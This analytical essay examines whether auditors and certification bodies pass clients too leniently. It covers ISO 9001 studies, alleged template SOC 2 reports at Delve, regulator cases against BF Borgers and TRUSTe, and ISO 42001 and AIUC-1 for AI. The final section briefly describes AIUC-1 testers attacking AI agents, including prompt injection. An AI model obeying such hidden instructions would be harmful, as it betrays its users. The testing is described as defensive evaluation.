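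These figures also limit how much opinion shopping can explain. If 11% of companies change auditor in a year and Lennox's 17% applied to all of those changes, only about 2% of companies a year would be switching to get a better opinion, far too few to account for a clean-opinion rate near 100%. But this estimate leaves out companies that get a better opinion by threatening to leave, and companies that stay because their present auditor is lenient. The American Accounting Association's *Opinion-shopping for auditors pays off for troubled firms* (2019) counts the second group as opinion shoppers too. The Californian drivers Hubbard studied put similar pressure on emissions testers without announcing a switch, because they were more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car.

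### What an auditor risks by being lenient

Auditors have several reasons to be strict, and earlier research found more evidence for fear of lawsuits than for concern about reputation. Under American rules, the PCAOB can also revoke an audit firm's registration. The firm's clients can then no longer use its reports in new filings, and they generally have to pay another firm to audit the same accounts again. Clients therefore have a reason to avoid an auditor that might lose its registration, even if they would welcome a lenient verdict.

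American companies must promptly disclose a change of auditor and any disagreements with the departing auditor from the previous two years. Lennox cites a 1982 study by Smith and Nichols, who found that share prices fell when companies disclosed such disagreements. Britain had no comparable requirement to notify the stock exchange, so Lennox expected opinion shopping to be rarer in the United States, but his estimates show that disclosure did not eliminate the practice.

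EY is the clearest recent example of an auditor responding to bad publicity. The PCAOB publishes inspection records by firm name, and EY's was the worst of the Big Four for three years running. EY then spent heavily on audit quality and gave up fees by dropping dozens of clients. It is only one firm, and it might have done some of this anyway, but few auditors would drop that many clients if poor inspection results did them no harm. A certification body faces much less of this pressure because public directories of certificates don't show how well it audits.

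## Studies of ISO 9001 and ISO 27001 certification

Certification bodies rarely publish how many clients they refuse, and researchers have struggled to get even a list of the clients that passed. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) needed such lists when it set out to re-check firms certified to ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, in 12 Asian countries. It asked all 56 accreditation bodies in the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which Global ACI has since replaced, and 24 formally replied. The rules at the time required certification bodies to publish a directory of valid certificates or supply it on request. UNIDO's *ISO 9001* (2012) reports that one certification body said its list existed only on paper at its overseas headquarters, and that another would release only a sample. UNIDO's *ISO 9001 Relevance and Impact in Brazil* (2016) found that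 many certification bodies ignored this rule, and notes that the 2015 revision of the rules dropped it.

Certificate totals are not much help either, and Brazil's can't be used to work out how many firms lost a certificate. ISO's annual survey showed Brazil falling from 22,128 ISO 9001 certificates to 18,201 in a year, but only because some contributors had not sent their data. Brazil's own register listed 11,459, partly because it leaves out certificates issued under foreign accreditation.

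Even an accurate count of withdrawn certificates would mix firms that failed with firms that chose to drop their certificates. Sepeng, Lourens and colleagues (2024), in *Certification bodies' interpretation and application of the ISO 19011 audit process guidelines*, cite a 2023 finding by Clougherty and Grajek that organisations drop their certificates when renewal costs more than it is worth. Researchers have therefore turned to return visits, surveys, interviews and what later happens to certified firms.

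### Return visits in Asia and Brazil

Between January and April 2010, 28 consultants trained by UNIDO made one-day visits to about 560 certified manufacturers and construction companies in Asia. They scored each firm from 1 to 5 on 26 topics, such as internal audits and complaint handling. A score of 1 or 2 meant the evidence was missing or unconvincing. The default score of 3 meant the consultant saw no reason for concern. Twelve employees of Inmetro, Brazil's national measurement institute, used a similar form at 92 firms in 2015 and 2016.

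| | Asia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that the firm met the aims of ISO 9001 (4 or 5) | 49% | 64% |
| No reason to doubt it (3) | 43% | 30% |
| Evidence missing or unconvincing (1 or 2) | 8% | 6% |
| Evidence that the certifier's audit was effective missing or unconvincing | 14% | 9% |
| Firm weak at finding and removing the causes of its faults | 17% | 10% |

A firm could score 3 without giving the visitor any clear evidence that its system worked, and 43% of the Asian firms scored no better than 3. Certification may therefore be less reliable than it looks from the first two rows, which add up to 92% in Asia and 94% in Brazil.

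If a score of 1 or 2 means a false pass, 6% to 8% of these certificates were false, compared with 16% to 19% of passes in Britain's latest MOT survey. The comparison probably makes certification look more reliable than it is, because the visitors in Asia and Brazil did not repeat the original check, as the MOT examiners did, and they saw only firms that let them in.

In Asia, 46% of the firms contacted agreed to a visit. Most of the others said they were too busy, but UNIDO thought some were probably worried about what a visitor would find. If 30% of the firms that declined had unconvincing systems, the share among all the firms contacted would be 20%, compared with 8% among the firms visited. Certification bodies also withheld their lists, so the researchers had to find some firms through trade associations and marketing material. The missing firms probably made the results look better than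 a random sample would have.

The Brazilian sample had similar problems. Every firm had volunteered, and most were near Rio de Janeiro because the government had frozen Inmetro's travel budget. Staff of the national accreditation body helped run the project, and the certification bodies' trade association had a seat on its steering committee, so some of the people involved had an interest in a good result. The 6% was only about five firms, so even with a random sample the true share could have been anywhere from about 2% to 13%. None of the 25 or so firms with at least 200 employees did badly, but the rate among larger firms could still have been as high as 11%.

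UNIDO warned in both studies that the results were no reason for complacency. IAF, the accreditation bodies' association, was less cautious. *Study into the value of ISO 9001* (IAF, 2017) lists economic benefits, a good reputation and satisfied purchasers among the key findings in Asia, but doesn't mention the 8% or the withheld lists.

One test suggests that consultants can distinguish good firms from bad ones in a short visit. UNIDO asked large purchasers in Asia which of their certified suppliers performed well and which performed badly, then sent consultants to both kinds. The 33 good suppliers scored consistently higher than the 8 bad ones, although 8 is a very small group. Purchasers could evidently name poor suppliers that held the same certificate as the good ones.

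The visitors had no record of each firm's condition before its first audit, so the visits do not show why most certified firms looked sound. The one clue in the table is that, in both studies, visitors doubted the certifier's audit more often than they doubted the firm. In Asia they doubted 14% of the audits and 8% of the firms, so at least 6% of firms had an acceptable system despite a doubtful audit. Those firms presumably owed their quality to their own managers or consultants. That fits client selection, or repairs made before the auditor arrived, better than it fits faults caught by the audit.

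The table's last row also makes remediation look less reliable. About one in six firms in Asia was weak at finding and removing the causes of its faults, and if a firm repairs only the fault itself, the same fault may recur by the next audit.

The visitors in Brazil also compared seven certifiers. They doubted the audit in 3 of 12 cases at one certifier and in none of 15 at two others combined. Chance could easily produce a gap like this among seven certifiers, and UNIDO accepts that the samples were too small for firm conclusions. It still proposes that accreditation bodies use such visits to decide which certifiers to supervise more closely and which, because their clients do well, to supervise less. This would put pressure on lenient certifiers, but it would also reward any certifier that attracted good clients and hardly examined them. It would be fairer to compare the visitors' findings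 with the faults listed in the certifier's own reports.

UNIDO also used the method in China for a study published in 2015. In a foreword to the Brazilian study, IAF's chair described the results in China as generally positive.

### How firms choose a certification body

Many certified firms say they care more about a certification body's reputation than about its price. Monash University's *Selection, experience and satisfaction with ISO 9001 certification body and auditors* is based on 596 replies (a 12% response rate) to a questionnaire sent to 4,000 firms in Australia and 1,000 in New Zealand. Firms usually asked other firms for advice and relied on the certification body's reputation. Most wanted the certificate for external reasons, such as a customer's demand.

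The same survey gives some evidence that clients do not always prefer leniency. Firms reported greater benefits from certification when they described their certification body as strict or its service as good, and strictness and service mattered more than brand or price. Strict audits may force firms to make useful improvements. But firms that want to improve may also choose strict auditors, and they would probably have benefited more from any audit. The replies come from the 12% of firms that cared enough to answer, and the accreditation body for the two countries paid for the research and helped to collect the data.

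Firms do not often change certification bodies. In *Audit and Certification*, an earlier survey of 725 certified organisations in the same countries, Castka (2013) found that about 20% had ever switched. By comparison, about 11% of American companies change their financial auditor in a single year. Of the firms that had switched certification bodies, 70% in New Zealand said another body had offered more valuable services, and about 55% in Australia said their old one had been difficult to deal with.

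A certification body can be difficult because it insists on the standard or because it is hard to reach, so the 55% is an upper limit on the share of Australian switchers who left because their auditor was strict. That would mean at most about one in nine certified Australian firms had ever switched for this reason, which seems too few to explain a near-perfect pass rate. However, the survey covered only firms that held a certificate, and it could not count auditors who became more lenient to keep a client.

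The Brazilian project included a larger survey, which 1,206 of more than 12,000 certified firms answered. It included direct questions about choosing an easy certifier, and the answers below combine "agree" and "strongly agree".

| Statement | Firms that agreed |
|---|---|
| We chose the certification body because we heard it was the easiest | 5% |
| Our consultant chose it for us | 14% |
| We chose the cheapest | 22% |
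| The initial audit was very easy | 18% |
| The auditors advised us how to solve the problems they found | 49% |
| The auditors never raise nonconformities at surveillance audits | 9% |

Few managers would admit to looking for the easiest examiner, so the 5% figure is probably too low. The 14% may matter more, because a consultant whose clients leave the choice to it can send them all to a certification body that rarely objects, without their knowing. Almost 90% of the firms had used a consultant, and 22% said the consultant had answered most of the auditor's questions.

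Advice from auditors was much more common than the rules suggest, although some firms may have been describing the general advice that the rules permit. Others were clearly getting more, because 6% said their certification body also carried out their internal audits, which the rules forbid. Clients seem to want this help. Castka found that managers in Australia and New Zealand expected auditors to provide solutions, even though they said they understood the difference between auditing and consulting. Such advice can improve a firm and is a form of remediation, but the auditor may then be judging its own advice at the next visit.

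Clients can also be dissatisfied with lenient auditors. One Brazilian firm told UNIDO that it once had "an auditor who never raised any nonconformities, and our system deteriorated". It had since changed auditors and was happier, even though the new auditor gave it more faults to correct.

Buyers put little pressure on certification bodies. Only 32% of the large purchasers surveyed in Asia could name their local accreditation body, and many in Brazil did not know that they could complain to a supplier's certification body about repeated problems. Such buyers would probably blame the supplier for a bad product, so certifiers would have little reason to worry about their reputations, which is what keeps a certifier honest in Strausz's model. Some Brazilian purchasers audited their suppliers themselves, and 7% of those said they had found problems serious enough to cast doubt on a supplier's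 certificate.

Certification bodies can also reach different verdicts without any of them trying to please a client. Sepeng and colleagues interviewed managers at three of the ten accredited South African certification bodies they had approached. They found that the bodies interpreted the international guidelines for auditing differently and so gave their auditors different instructions. Four of the bodies that did not take part could not get permission from their head offices abroad.

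### Weak audits and bought certificates in China

People who work with Chinese suppliers describe a much more lenient system than UNIDO's visitors did. *Faking ISO 9001 in China* (Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral, 2019) draws on interviews with 40 quality managers, consultants and auditors between 2014 and 2016. Close to 90% of them mentioned lax audits, and around 70% said that auditors might renew a certificate or carry out a surveillance audit without visiting the company.

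The interviewees used the word "fake" for several things. The crudest is a counterfeit, made by changing the name on a real certificate. Another is a certificate from a body without recognised accreditation, whose owner has sometimes invented the accreditation body too. Neither affects the pass rate of an accredited certification body, because no accredited body made the decision to certify.

The interviewees thought that real but undeserved certificates were more common. In what the researchers call a "paper-worked" certificate, an accredited body approves a company based on a few generic documents, often copied from elsewhere. In an "implemented-but-not-in-use" certificate, a consultant writes a fuller system that nobody at the company follows, and the company keeps invented records to show the auditors. Both are false passes, although the second could fool an auditor who was trying to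 do the job properly. About 70% of interviewees thought that counterfeits were not the majority of fakes, because a company has little reason to forge a certificate if it can easily get a genuine one.

Boiral had earlier compared ISO certificates to academic degrees. A degree helps an employer because weaker students find it harder to get one, and a certificate is supposed to help a buyer in the same way. If any company can get the certificate by paying, its likelihood ratio is 1, so it gives the buyer no evidence about the company. One manager told the researchers that ISO 9001 meant nothing to him because "I put 6,000 euros on the table and I simply buy it".

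This is the strongest evidence of leniency in the research on ISO 9001, but it cannot show how common leniency is. The percentages describe 40 interviewees, not the nearly 300,000 certificates then in force in China. The researchers found interviewees partly by asking earlier ones to recommend others, which tends to bring in people with similar views. Some interviewees were consultants or auditors who competed with the local firms they criticised. By contrast, UNIDO's samples probably understated leniency, since companies with a certificate but no working system would be unlikely to invite an inspector. The actual extent of leniency in China may lie between what the two studies suggest, but neither can be used to estimate it.

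Certification speed is one of the few things both groups measured. Heras-Saizarbitoria and Boiral say that firms normally need 12 to 18 months to build a system and get it certified. They cite UNIDO's Chinese study, in which 7% of firms said they had taken less than three months and nearly 34% had taken four to six. Among recently certified firms, close to 12% had taken less than three months. Brazil was not far below the overall 7%, with 5% of firms claiming to have taken less than three months. Very fast certification is a good reason to look more closely, though some of these firms may already have had most of the system in place.

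The interviews also include a rare account of a certification body refusing certificates on a large scale. An international body opened an office in China, which within weeks had sent some 700 certificates to the American office for approval. The American office concluded that they were fake, closed the Chinese office and reported it. If the body's pass rate counted only the certificates it issued, it would not have shown outsiders any of this.

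### Whether certified firms do better

Studies of what happens to firms after certification don't depend on opinions of the audit, but they have to account for existing differences between certified and uncertified firms. Suppose that 5% of stable firms and 25% of shaky ones close within a few years, whether or not they are certified. If 80 of 100 certified firms are stable but only 40 of 100 uncertified ones are, 9 certified firms and 17 uncertified ones will close. Certification will then appear to cut closures almost in half, even though it has no effect.

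Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, tried to remove this effect by comparing companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that had not, using a sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. They estimated each company's chance of adopting the standard in a given year from its record over the previous two years, including its payroll, number of employees, injury rate and injury costs (online appendix). They then matched adopters with non-adopters that had a similar estimated chance. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business afterwards.

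Matching accounts only for differences that appear in the records, and a company's prospects may not appear there. A company that has just won a large customer will probably survive, and it may need a certificate because of that customer. A company whose owner plans to close it next year has no reason to start on a three-year certificate. Both situations would raise the survival rate of adopters relative to non-adopters even if ISO 9001 had no effect, and they might not show in the previous two years' payroll.

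The result therefore supports client selection, remediation or both as explanations. It is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that certified firms are no different from uncertified ones, but it provides very little evidence about whether certification bodies are lenient. A company that reorganises its work to meet ISO 9001 might become more likely to survive even if the auditor passed it without examining it. To measure what the audit adds, researchers would need to compare certified firms with similar firms that adopted the standard without an audit, or compare the clients of strict and lenient certification bodies.

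Research on ISO 14001, a related standard for environmental management, has compared certified sites with one another. Aravind and Christmann (2011) separated facilities that had put the standard into practice from those that had done little to maintain their systems after adopting it. Ferron Vilchez (2016) reports that the second group's environmental performance was not significantly different from that of facilities without ISO 14001. A buyer who chose a supplier for its certificate could therefore get one that was no cleaner than an uncertified competitor.

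This is some evidence of leniency, in the sense that the certificate did not distinguish firms that practised the standard from firms that barely did. The auditors may not have enforced the standard, or the standard may have been too easy to satisfy. ISO 14001 requires a firm to have a system for managing its effects on the environment but does not limit pollution, so a dirty factory can hold a valid certificate. The comparison does not show that good practice caused the better results at the other sites, because managers who take a standard seriously may run cleaner factories anyway. A difference that is not statistically significant may also still exist.

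### What carries over to ISO 27001

The visits in Asia and Brazil, the Chinese interviews and the Californian comparison all concerned ISO 9001. They apply only by analogy to ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security. Inmetro's 2015 survey found very little interest in ISO 27001 among both Brazilian purchasers and certified firms, so a survey of the standard's effects in Brazil would have had few firms to study.

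Some of the ISO 9001 findings probably apply to ISO 27001 too. Certification to either standard follows the same general rules, and the client pays for it. A security policy written by a consultant can go unread as easily as a quality manual can. Nothing in the surveys suggests that clients would be less keen on their auditors' advice about security.

Evidence about outcomes is harder to get for ISO 27001 than for ISO 9001. Customers can judge a supplier's quality from every delivery, so Asian purchasers could tell UNIDO which certified suppliers were good. But they learn about a supplier's poor security only if a breach occurs, is noticed and is admitted by the supplier. A firm with good monitoring will also discover breaches that a careless one would miss, so a count of reported breaches could make the safer firm look worse. Many certificates also cover only part of a company, and a breach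 may start in another part.

Serious breaches are also so rare that studying them requires very large samples. Suppose that 3% of uncertified firms have a serious breach each year and that certification cuts this to 2% (these figures are also invented). Researchers would need about 3,800 certified firms and as many uncertified ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference from one year of records. This sample would be nearly eight times the size of the Californian one. Researchers would also have to match the two groups on how attractive they were to attackers, which they cannot determine from payroll and injury records.

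Return visits would need far fewer firms, and for ISO 27001 they might be easier to score than UNIDO's were. Judging whether a company has a culture of continual improvement is a matter of opinion, but a visitor can test security by trying to log in with a former employee's account or asking the company to restore last week's backup.

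## Case reports of audit failures

A return visit to a certified company shows only the state the company is in. Leaked files and official investigations sometimes also reveal what its auditor did before passing it. Cases revealed this way usually become public only because something went wrong, so they can show how leniency works but not how common it is. The most detailed recent case concerns SOC 2 reports, and the company at its centre denies the main allegations.

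### What Delve sold

Delve is an American start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and ISO 27001 certificates and comply with privacy laws. Two MIT dropouts founded it in 2023, and it soon reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Delve reports having more than 1,700 customers in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. Its software gathers information about a client's staff and systems, supplies templates for policies and records, and gives auditors a dashboard for reviewing the evidence.

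Delve, like the consultants who advertise perfect pass rates, does not decide who passes. An accounting firm has to sign a SOC 2 report, and a certification body issues an ISO 27001 certificate. Delve's clients can bring their own auditor or use one from its network.

The client and the auditor are each supposed to write part of a SOC 2 report. The client describes its system and lists its controls, the measures it takes to protect data. The auditor decides how to test those controls, runs the tests, records the results and gives an opinion. A Type II report covers how well the controls worked over a period, which was three months for many of Delve's clients.

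McKenzie's *Delve into compliance theatre* attributes the demand for such services to the spread of SOC 2 requirements from company to company. This spread brought in many more firms and created a market for cheap compliance.

### The leaked reports

In late December 2025, hundreds of Delve's clients received an anonymous email saying that a spreadsheet linking to their audit reports was public. Delve's chief executive confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but assured clients that their reports were valid. In March 2026, DeepDelver published an analysis of the files in *Delve* (2026). DeepDelver is the pseudonym of someone who claims to work for a former client and to have had help from people at other clients.

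The files included 494 SOC 2 reports. The same sentence about security software appeared in 493 of them, and two other sentences, one ungrammatical, were almost as common. DeepDelver alleges that the reports were nearly identical apart from the client's name, signature, short description and diagrams.

All 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the response to security incidents because none had been reported, and all left out the same word in that sentence. They also all stated that no customer had left during the period and that no key person's role had changed significantly.

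Some drafts contained the auditor's tests, results and opinion before the client had supplied its description or signature. One was for a company called "g", apparently because someone testing the system had typed that letter into most of the boxes. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises a related allegation that conclusions were written before the periods they covered had ended.

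DeepDelver also accuses Delve of supplying false evidence. Delve allegedly offered clients ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place, and marked security training and laptop checks as complete for employees who had done neither.

Delve denies producing fake reports or evidence. It says that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and that some overlap is "expected" because many clients adopt the same standard controls. It describes the minutes and policies as templates for clients to edit. The Tech reports that on 3 April the founders called the posts part of a "coordinated smear campaign" that used fabricated claims and took data out of context.

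The two accounts agree that Delve gives the customer a draft report to edit before any testing of the controls by the auditors. Delve does not address in its response whether those drafts already contained test results and an opinion. If they did, the main question is whether the auditors then did any testing of their own.

### Why uniform results were a warning

Delve's explanation could account for much of the shared wording. Companies that use the same controls may well describe them in the same words, and auditors reuse templates. But test results should depend on the client.

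The lack of security incidents is weaker evidence of audit failure than it seems. If 1% of companies had an incident to report in any three-month period, there would be about a 7% chance that none of the 259 reports contained one. DeepDelver accepts that this result is possible.

The lack of departing customers is much harder to explain. If only 5% of companies lost a customer in three months, the chance that none of 259 did would be about one in 590,000. The files include duplicates and test documents, so there are probably fewer than 259 separate companies, but even with 100 the chance would be 0.6%.

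Duos Edge, part of a listed company, provides a more direct test because it replaced the standard description with a much more detailed one of its own. According to DeepDelver, the auditor still used the same tests and reached the same conclusions as it did for every other client, and it did not test many of the security measures in the new description. If that is right, the auditor's results did not depend on what the client had told it.

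The results could also have been default text that auditors were meant to replace after testing. If so, the final reports should differ from the drafts. DeepDelver compared the two for a company called Ziina and found that only the auditor's digital signature had changed, and says the same is true of the other clients. The auditors' working papers would be better evidence, because an auditor who tested everything and found no problems might also leave the draft unchanged.

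The leak came mostly from a spreadsheet of one audit firm's work, so it cannot represent all of Delve's clients. DeepDelver describes a report on the software company Lovable by another firm, Prescient Assurance, in which the tests and conclusions were specific to Lovable. Delve had apparently supplied its usual description and list of controls for that report too. This suggests that a client's use of Delve did not determine how carefully the auditor worked.

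### A perfect record as a sales argument

DeepDelver's company worried that an auditor would reject the ready-made evidence. Delve's staff allegedly replied that Delve had never failed an audit and that auditors had never raised an issue with its process. If the auditors were signing whatever they received, that record could have been accurate, but it would have been no evidence that the client was secure.

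The company accepted the evidence anyway. DeepDelver admits that it adopted policies it knew to be inaccurate because it had no time to rewrite them. Several large customers then accepted its SOC 2 report without reading it. Others asked for proof, such as the results of a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system. The company had no such results and lost some of those deals. The report did little to help it with these stricter buyers, who learned about its security by asking their own questions.

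### When one platform supplies the clients

DeepDelver estimates that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months used one of two audit firms, Accorp or Gradient. Delve says clients are free to choose and that the firms in its network are independent and well established. The estimate and Delve's account could both be true, since a client in a hurry will often take the auditor it is offered. Some of the Brazilian firms similarly let their consultant choose the certification body.

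Such referrals weaken DeAngelo's argument that an auditor with many clients can afford to lose one, because the auditor's income can depend on the single platform that refers them. In the earlier deterrence example, failing a client cost the auditor $120,000 on average. Suppose that one platform refers 300 clients, each worth $150,000 over five years, and that each time the auditor fails one, there is a 10% chance that the platform sends them all elsewhere. Failing a client then costs an average of $4.5 million, nearly 40 times as much.

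Low fees may also contribute to audit failures. Auditors in Gujarat skipped samples when the fee was too low to pay for them. DeepDelver reports that a director of Gradient offered to arrange both a SOC 2 report and an ISO 27001 certificate for less than $2,000, which would pay for very little of a qualified auditor's time.

### What has happened since

Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Delve offered its clients free re-audits and penetration tests. It also planned to drop substandard audit firms from its network, and its chief executive said publicly that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. At least one lawsuit over a data breach names Delve as a defendant.

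None of this is a finding by a court, regulator or accreditation body. A company facing false accusations might make the same offers to keep its customers. The free re-audits could become useful evidence if somebody published how many clients failed them, counting the faults the new auditors found on arrival. But clients who suspect their security is poor have a reason not to volunteer.

### How the accountants' body responded

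The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the standards for SOC 2 work, and its magazine had described the problem before DeepDelver's post appeared. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026), accountants complained about software vendors that promised results in weeks or even hours and passed clients to networks of often small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien of Schellman said that any five reports from such a source would be "exactly the same, with a different client logo". Schellman had an interest in this criticism because it competes with cheaper auditors, but anyone with five of the reports could check the claim.

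The article also warns that an accountant's independence may come into question if the referring platform promises clients a favourable outcome. Telling clients that nobody has ever failed comes close to such a promise.

The AICPA oversees this work through peer review, in which other accountants examine a sample of a firm's files. The sample must include SOC 2 work if the firm does any, according to the AICPA. But reading a single file is a poor way to detect copying, because a copied report can look complete and sensible on its own.

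In May 2026 the AICPA sent peer reviewers an alert about this weakness. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the alert without mentioning Delve. The AICPA asks reviewers to find out how a firm uses outside platforms, whether its timetables are reasonable and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the answers are worrying, reviewers may select several files, often about five, from different partners and compare them with one another and with the previous year's reports. The AICPA calls engagements with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests "nonconforming", meaning that they do not meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change how it manages quality or let an outsider review its finished work.

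Comparing five reports is enough to catch wholesale copying. If 80% of a firm's reports came from one template, five chosen at random would include at least two copies more than 99% of the time. If only 20% did, a reviewer would find at least two copies 26% of the time. A firm could also avoid detection by rewording each report, so reviewers still need to check that somebody carried out the tests.

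The AICPA planned to support the alert from 1 June by contacting the leaders of reviews at firms that do SOC 2 work. It also has specialists re-examine some of the reviewers' conclusions. But alerts carry limited authority. An earlier edition, AICPA's *Reviewer alert* (2025), states that its Peer Review Board has not approved the contents and that they are not official guidance.

New firms can also operate for some time without review. Pearlman points out in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that the first review is ordinarily due 18 months after a firm enrols. A firm that signs 20 reports a month could issue 360 in that time while truthfully telling clients that it belongs to the peer review programme.

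For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Rubbinaccio (2026) collected 24,041 peer review records and identified 261 firms that do SOC 2 audits. Rubbinaccio works for one of Delve's competitors, but the exercise shows that buyers and other outsiders can look up an auditor's record, which they can rarely do for a certification body.

### Two cases brought by regulators

In 2024, after an official investigation, the SEC permanently barred BF Borgers, an American accounting firm with more than 100 listed clients, from auditing listed companies. It found that staff had copied working papers from earlier audits, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never took place. The firm accepted the ban without admitting or denying the findings.

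Investors could not detect the copying from BF Borgers' opinions, but the SEC could demand the working papers. The PCAOB could read them too, so having an inspector with full access was not enough to prevent the copying.

TRUSTe, an American company that sold privacy seals to websites, told the public that it re-checked its certified clients every year. In 2014 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection regulator, brought a case against it for skipping many of those checks. When a provider skips a check, the website cannot fail it, so the website keeps its seal and the provider's pass rate is unaffected.

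The economist Benjamin Edelman had already found in 2011 that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than websites without one. He argued that a seal is most useful to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust, so an undemanding certifier attracts untrustworthy applicants. Suppose that 10% of trustworthy sites and 20% of untrustworthy ones apply, and all of them pass. The odds that a site with a seal is trustworthy are then half the odds for a site picked at random. The seal is informative in this example, but it should make a visitor more wary.

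### Who exposed them

The allegations about Delve came from an unknown person's email and a former client's analysis, while regulators established the facts about BF Borgers and TRUSTe. Those two cases are stronger evidence because of the regulators' powers. The SEC could compare what BF Borgers had recorded with what it had done. DeepDelver had mostly drafts to work from, and readers cannot judge the motives of an anonymous author.

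Independent safety ratings existed for websites with and without the seal, so Edelman needed neither a leak nor legal powers. Few buyers of SOC 2 reports have anything comparable. Suppliers generally share the reports in confidence, so each buyer sees one report at a time. An auditor that copied its reports could therefore satisfy each buyer for a long time, until somebody compared the reports.

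## Early records of AI certificates and audits

Companies that sell AI products can now get AI-specific certificates. ISO 42001 covers how a company manages its AI. AIUC-1, a newer American certificate, covers individual AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision. Almost all the public information about audit results comes from companies that passed or firms that sell the audits.

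### A certificate for the company, not its AI

Manimbo and Sigman (2026) explain in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* that under ISO 42001, a company assesses how its AI systems could affect people and the business, identifies the risks, records them in a register and keeps working on them. Both work for Schellman, which sells ISO 42001 audits. The auditor checks that the company follows these procedures, which is different from testing how the AI behaves. A company whose chatbot sometimes reveals customers' data could still hold a valid certificate if it had recorded that risk and was following a reasonable plan to reduce it.

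In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that certify companies against ISO 42001 (ISO, 2025). The standard requires each certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. A company can announce that it holds the certificate, but the certificate does not entitle it to put a mark of approval on its chatbot.

The client also decides much of what the auditor examines. It determines whether it is a user, provider or developer of AI, names the systems to include, and explains in a "statement of applicability" which of the standard's controls it selected. For example, the certificate that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 covered four services: Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. A customer using another AWS service would have to check whether AWS had since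 added it.

### Who holds ISO 42001 certificates

The annual ISO Survey, the usual source for certificate totals, does not yet provide one for ISO 42001. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a certifier's summary of the survey, lists 16 standards, including one with only 26 certificates worldwide, but omits ISO 42001, which was then a year old.

Manimbo and Sigman report that certificate holders include developers of frontier models, software companies, law firms, medical device makers and advertising agencies. The vendor site AI CERTs names Google Cloud, Microsoft, Anthropic and AWS. These companies have ample resources and long experience with audits, so one would expect most to pass even a strict audit. Early applicants for a voluntary certificate are probably better prepared than later ones will be, which is a form of client selection.

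This record does not include refusals to certify. The general rules on what certification bodies must make public do not require them to disclose refusals, and ISO 42006 adds nothing to those rules. An outsider therefore cannot calculate a pass rate for ISO 42001, even for a single certification body.

AWS has published one result besides the certificate itself, reporting that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. AWS may have run its system well and corrected any faults before the auditors came back. But surveillance audits are short, so the auditors may not have looked at much. And if they had raised a few minor nonconformities, AWS could have kept its certificate and announced only that it had kept it.

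### What ISO 42006 requires of certifiers

Many firms began selling AI audits before anyone had agreed on what an AI auditor should know. BSI (2025) warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and a shortage of qualified auditors. It added that AI developers supplied many of the assurance services in Britain, which raised doubts about independence. BSI had a commercial interest in this warning because it sells ISO 42001 certification and the text of the new rulebook for AI auditors.

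ISO 42006 requires an auditor to have a university-level education, at least four years' full-time work in information technology or data protection, at least one year's work related to AI, 24 hours of training, and recent experience of auditing management systems. The audit team must understand machine learning, the client's line of business and the laws that apply to AI, and be able to trace a harmful incident back to the part of the system that failed. Until the end of 2027, a team leader can substitute experience of information-security audits for the required AI audits, presumably because so few people have done AI audits.

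These requirements should reduce false passes caused by ignorance but would do less about those caused by leniency. When researchers changed how audit firms in Gujarat were chosen and paid, the same firms reported more honestly, so a lack of skill was not their main problem.

A binding annex also sets rules for calculating how long an audit should take. A certification body that follows them has less room to undercut rivals by shortening audits, but it could still charge too little per day to pay for good auditors.

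The impartiality rules are stricter than the general ones. A certification body may not advise its ISO 42001 clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It may check whether a client is ready for an audit, but may not use that check to shorten the audit. It also may not carry out the client's internal audits, even under another name. UNIDO's Brazilian survey suggests that some certification bodies break the equivalent general rule. ISO 42006 also forbids certification bodies to outsource the work.

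Another rule deals with secrecy, which is a particular problem with AI companies. Before the audit, the client must say whether it will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the certification body decides it cannot audit adequately without this material, it must tell the client that the audit cannot go ahead until the client grants access. The rule is sensible, but it is another way for difficult cases to be left out of the pass rate, because a client that refuses access is not audited and so is not recorded as failing.

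The liability rule may have the most direct effect on incentives. It requires a certification body to have insurance, or an equivalent, that covers an appropriate amount in proportion to its clients' turnover. Having to pay damages for each false pass could deter a certification body from passing everyone, and insurance makes an injured party more likely to receive those damages. However, the insurer then pays them, so the certification body bears the cost only if the insurer charges careless certifiers more.

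ISO 42006 does not change the practice of clients paying their own auditors, and buyers may not push for stricter audits. In BSI's survey, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. This suggests demand for certificates, but not necessarily for strict requirements to get one.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing what customers care about, because its testers attack the AI agent and see what it does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* that the company had raised $15 million from investors including Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

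According to Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them optional depending on what the agent does. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company that holds the certificate. The tests cover invented answers, data leaks, harmful output, unsafe use of other software, and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads.

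| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the certificate | A company's system for managing AI | A specific agent or product |
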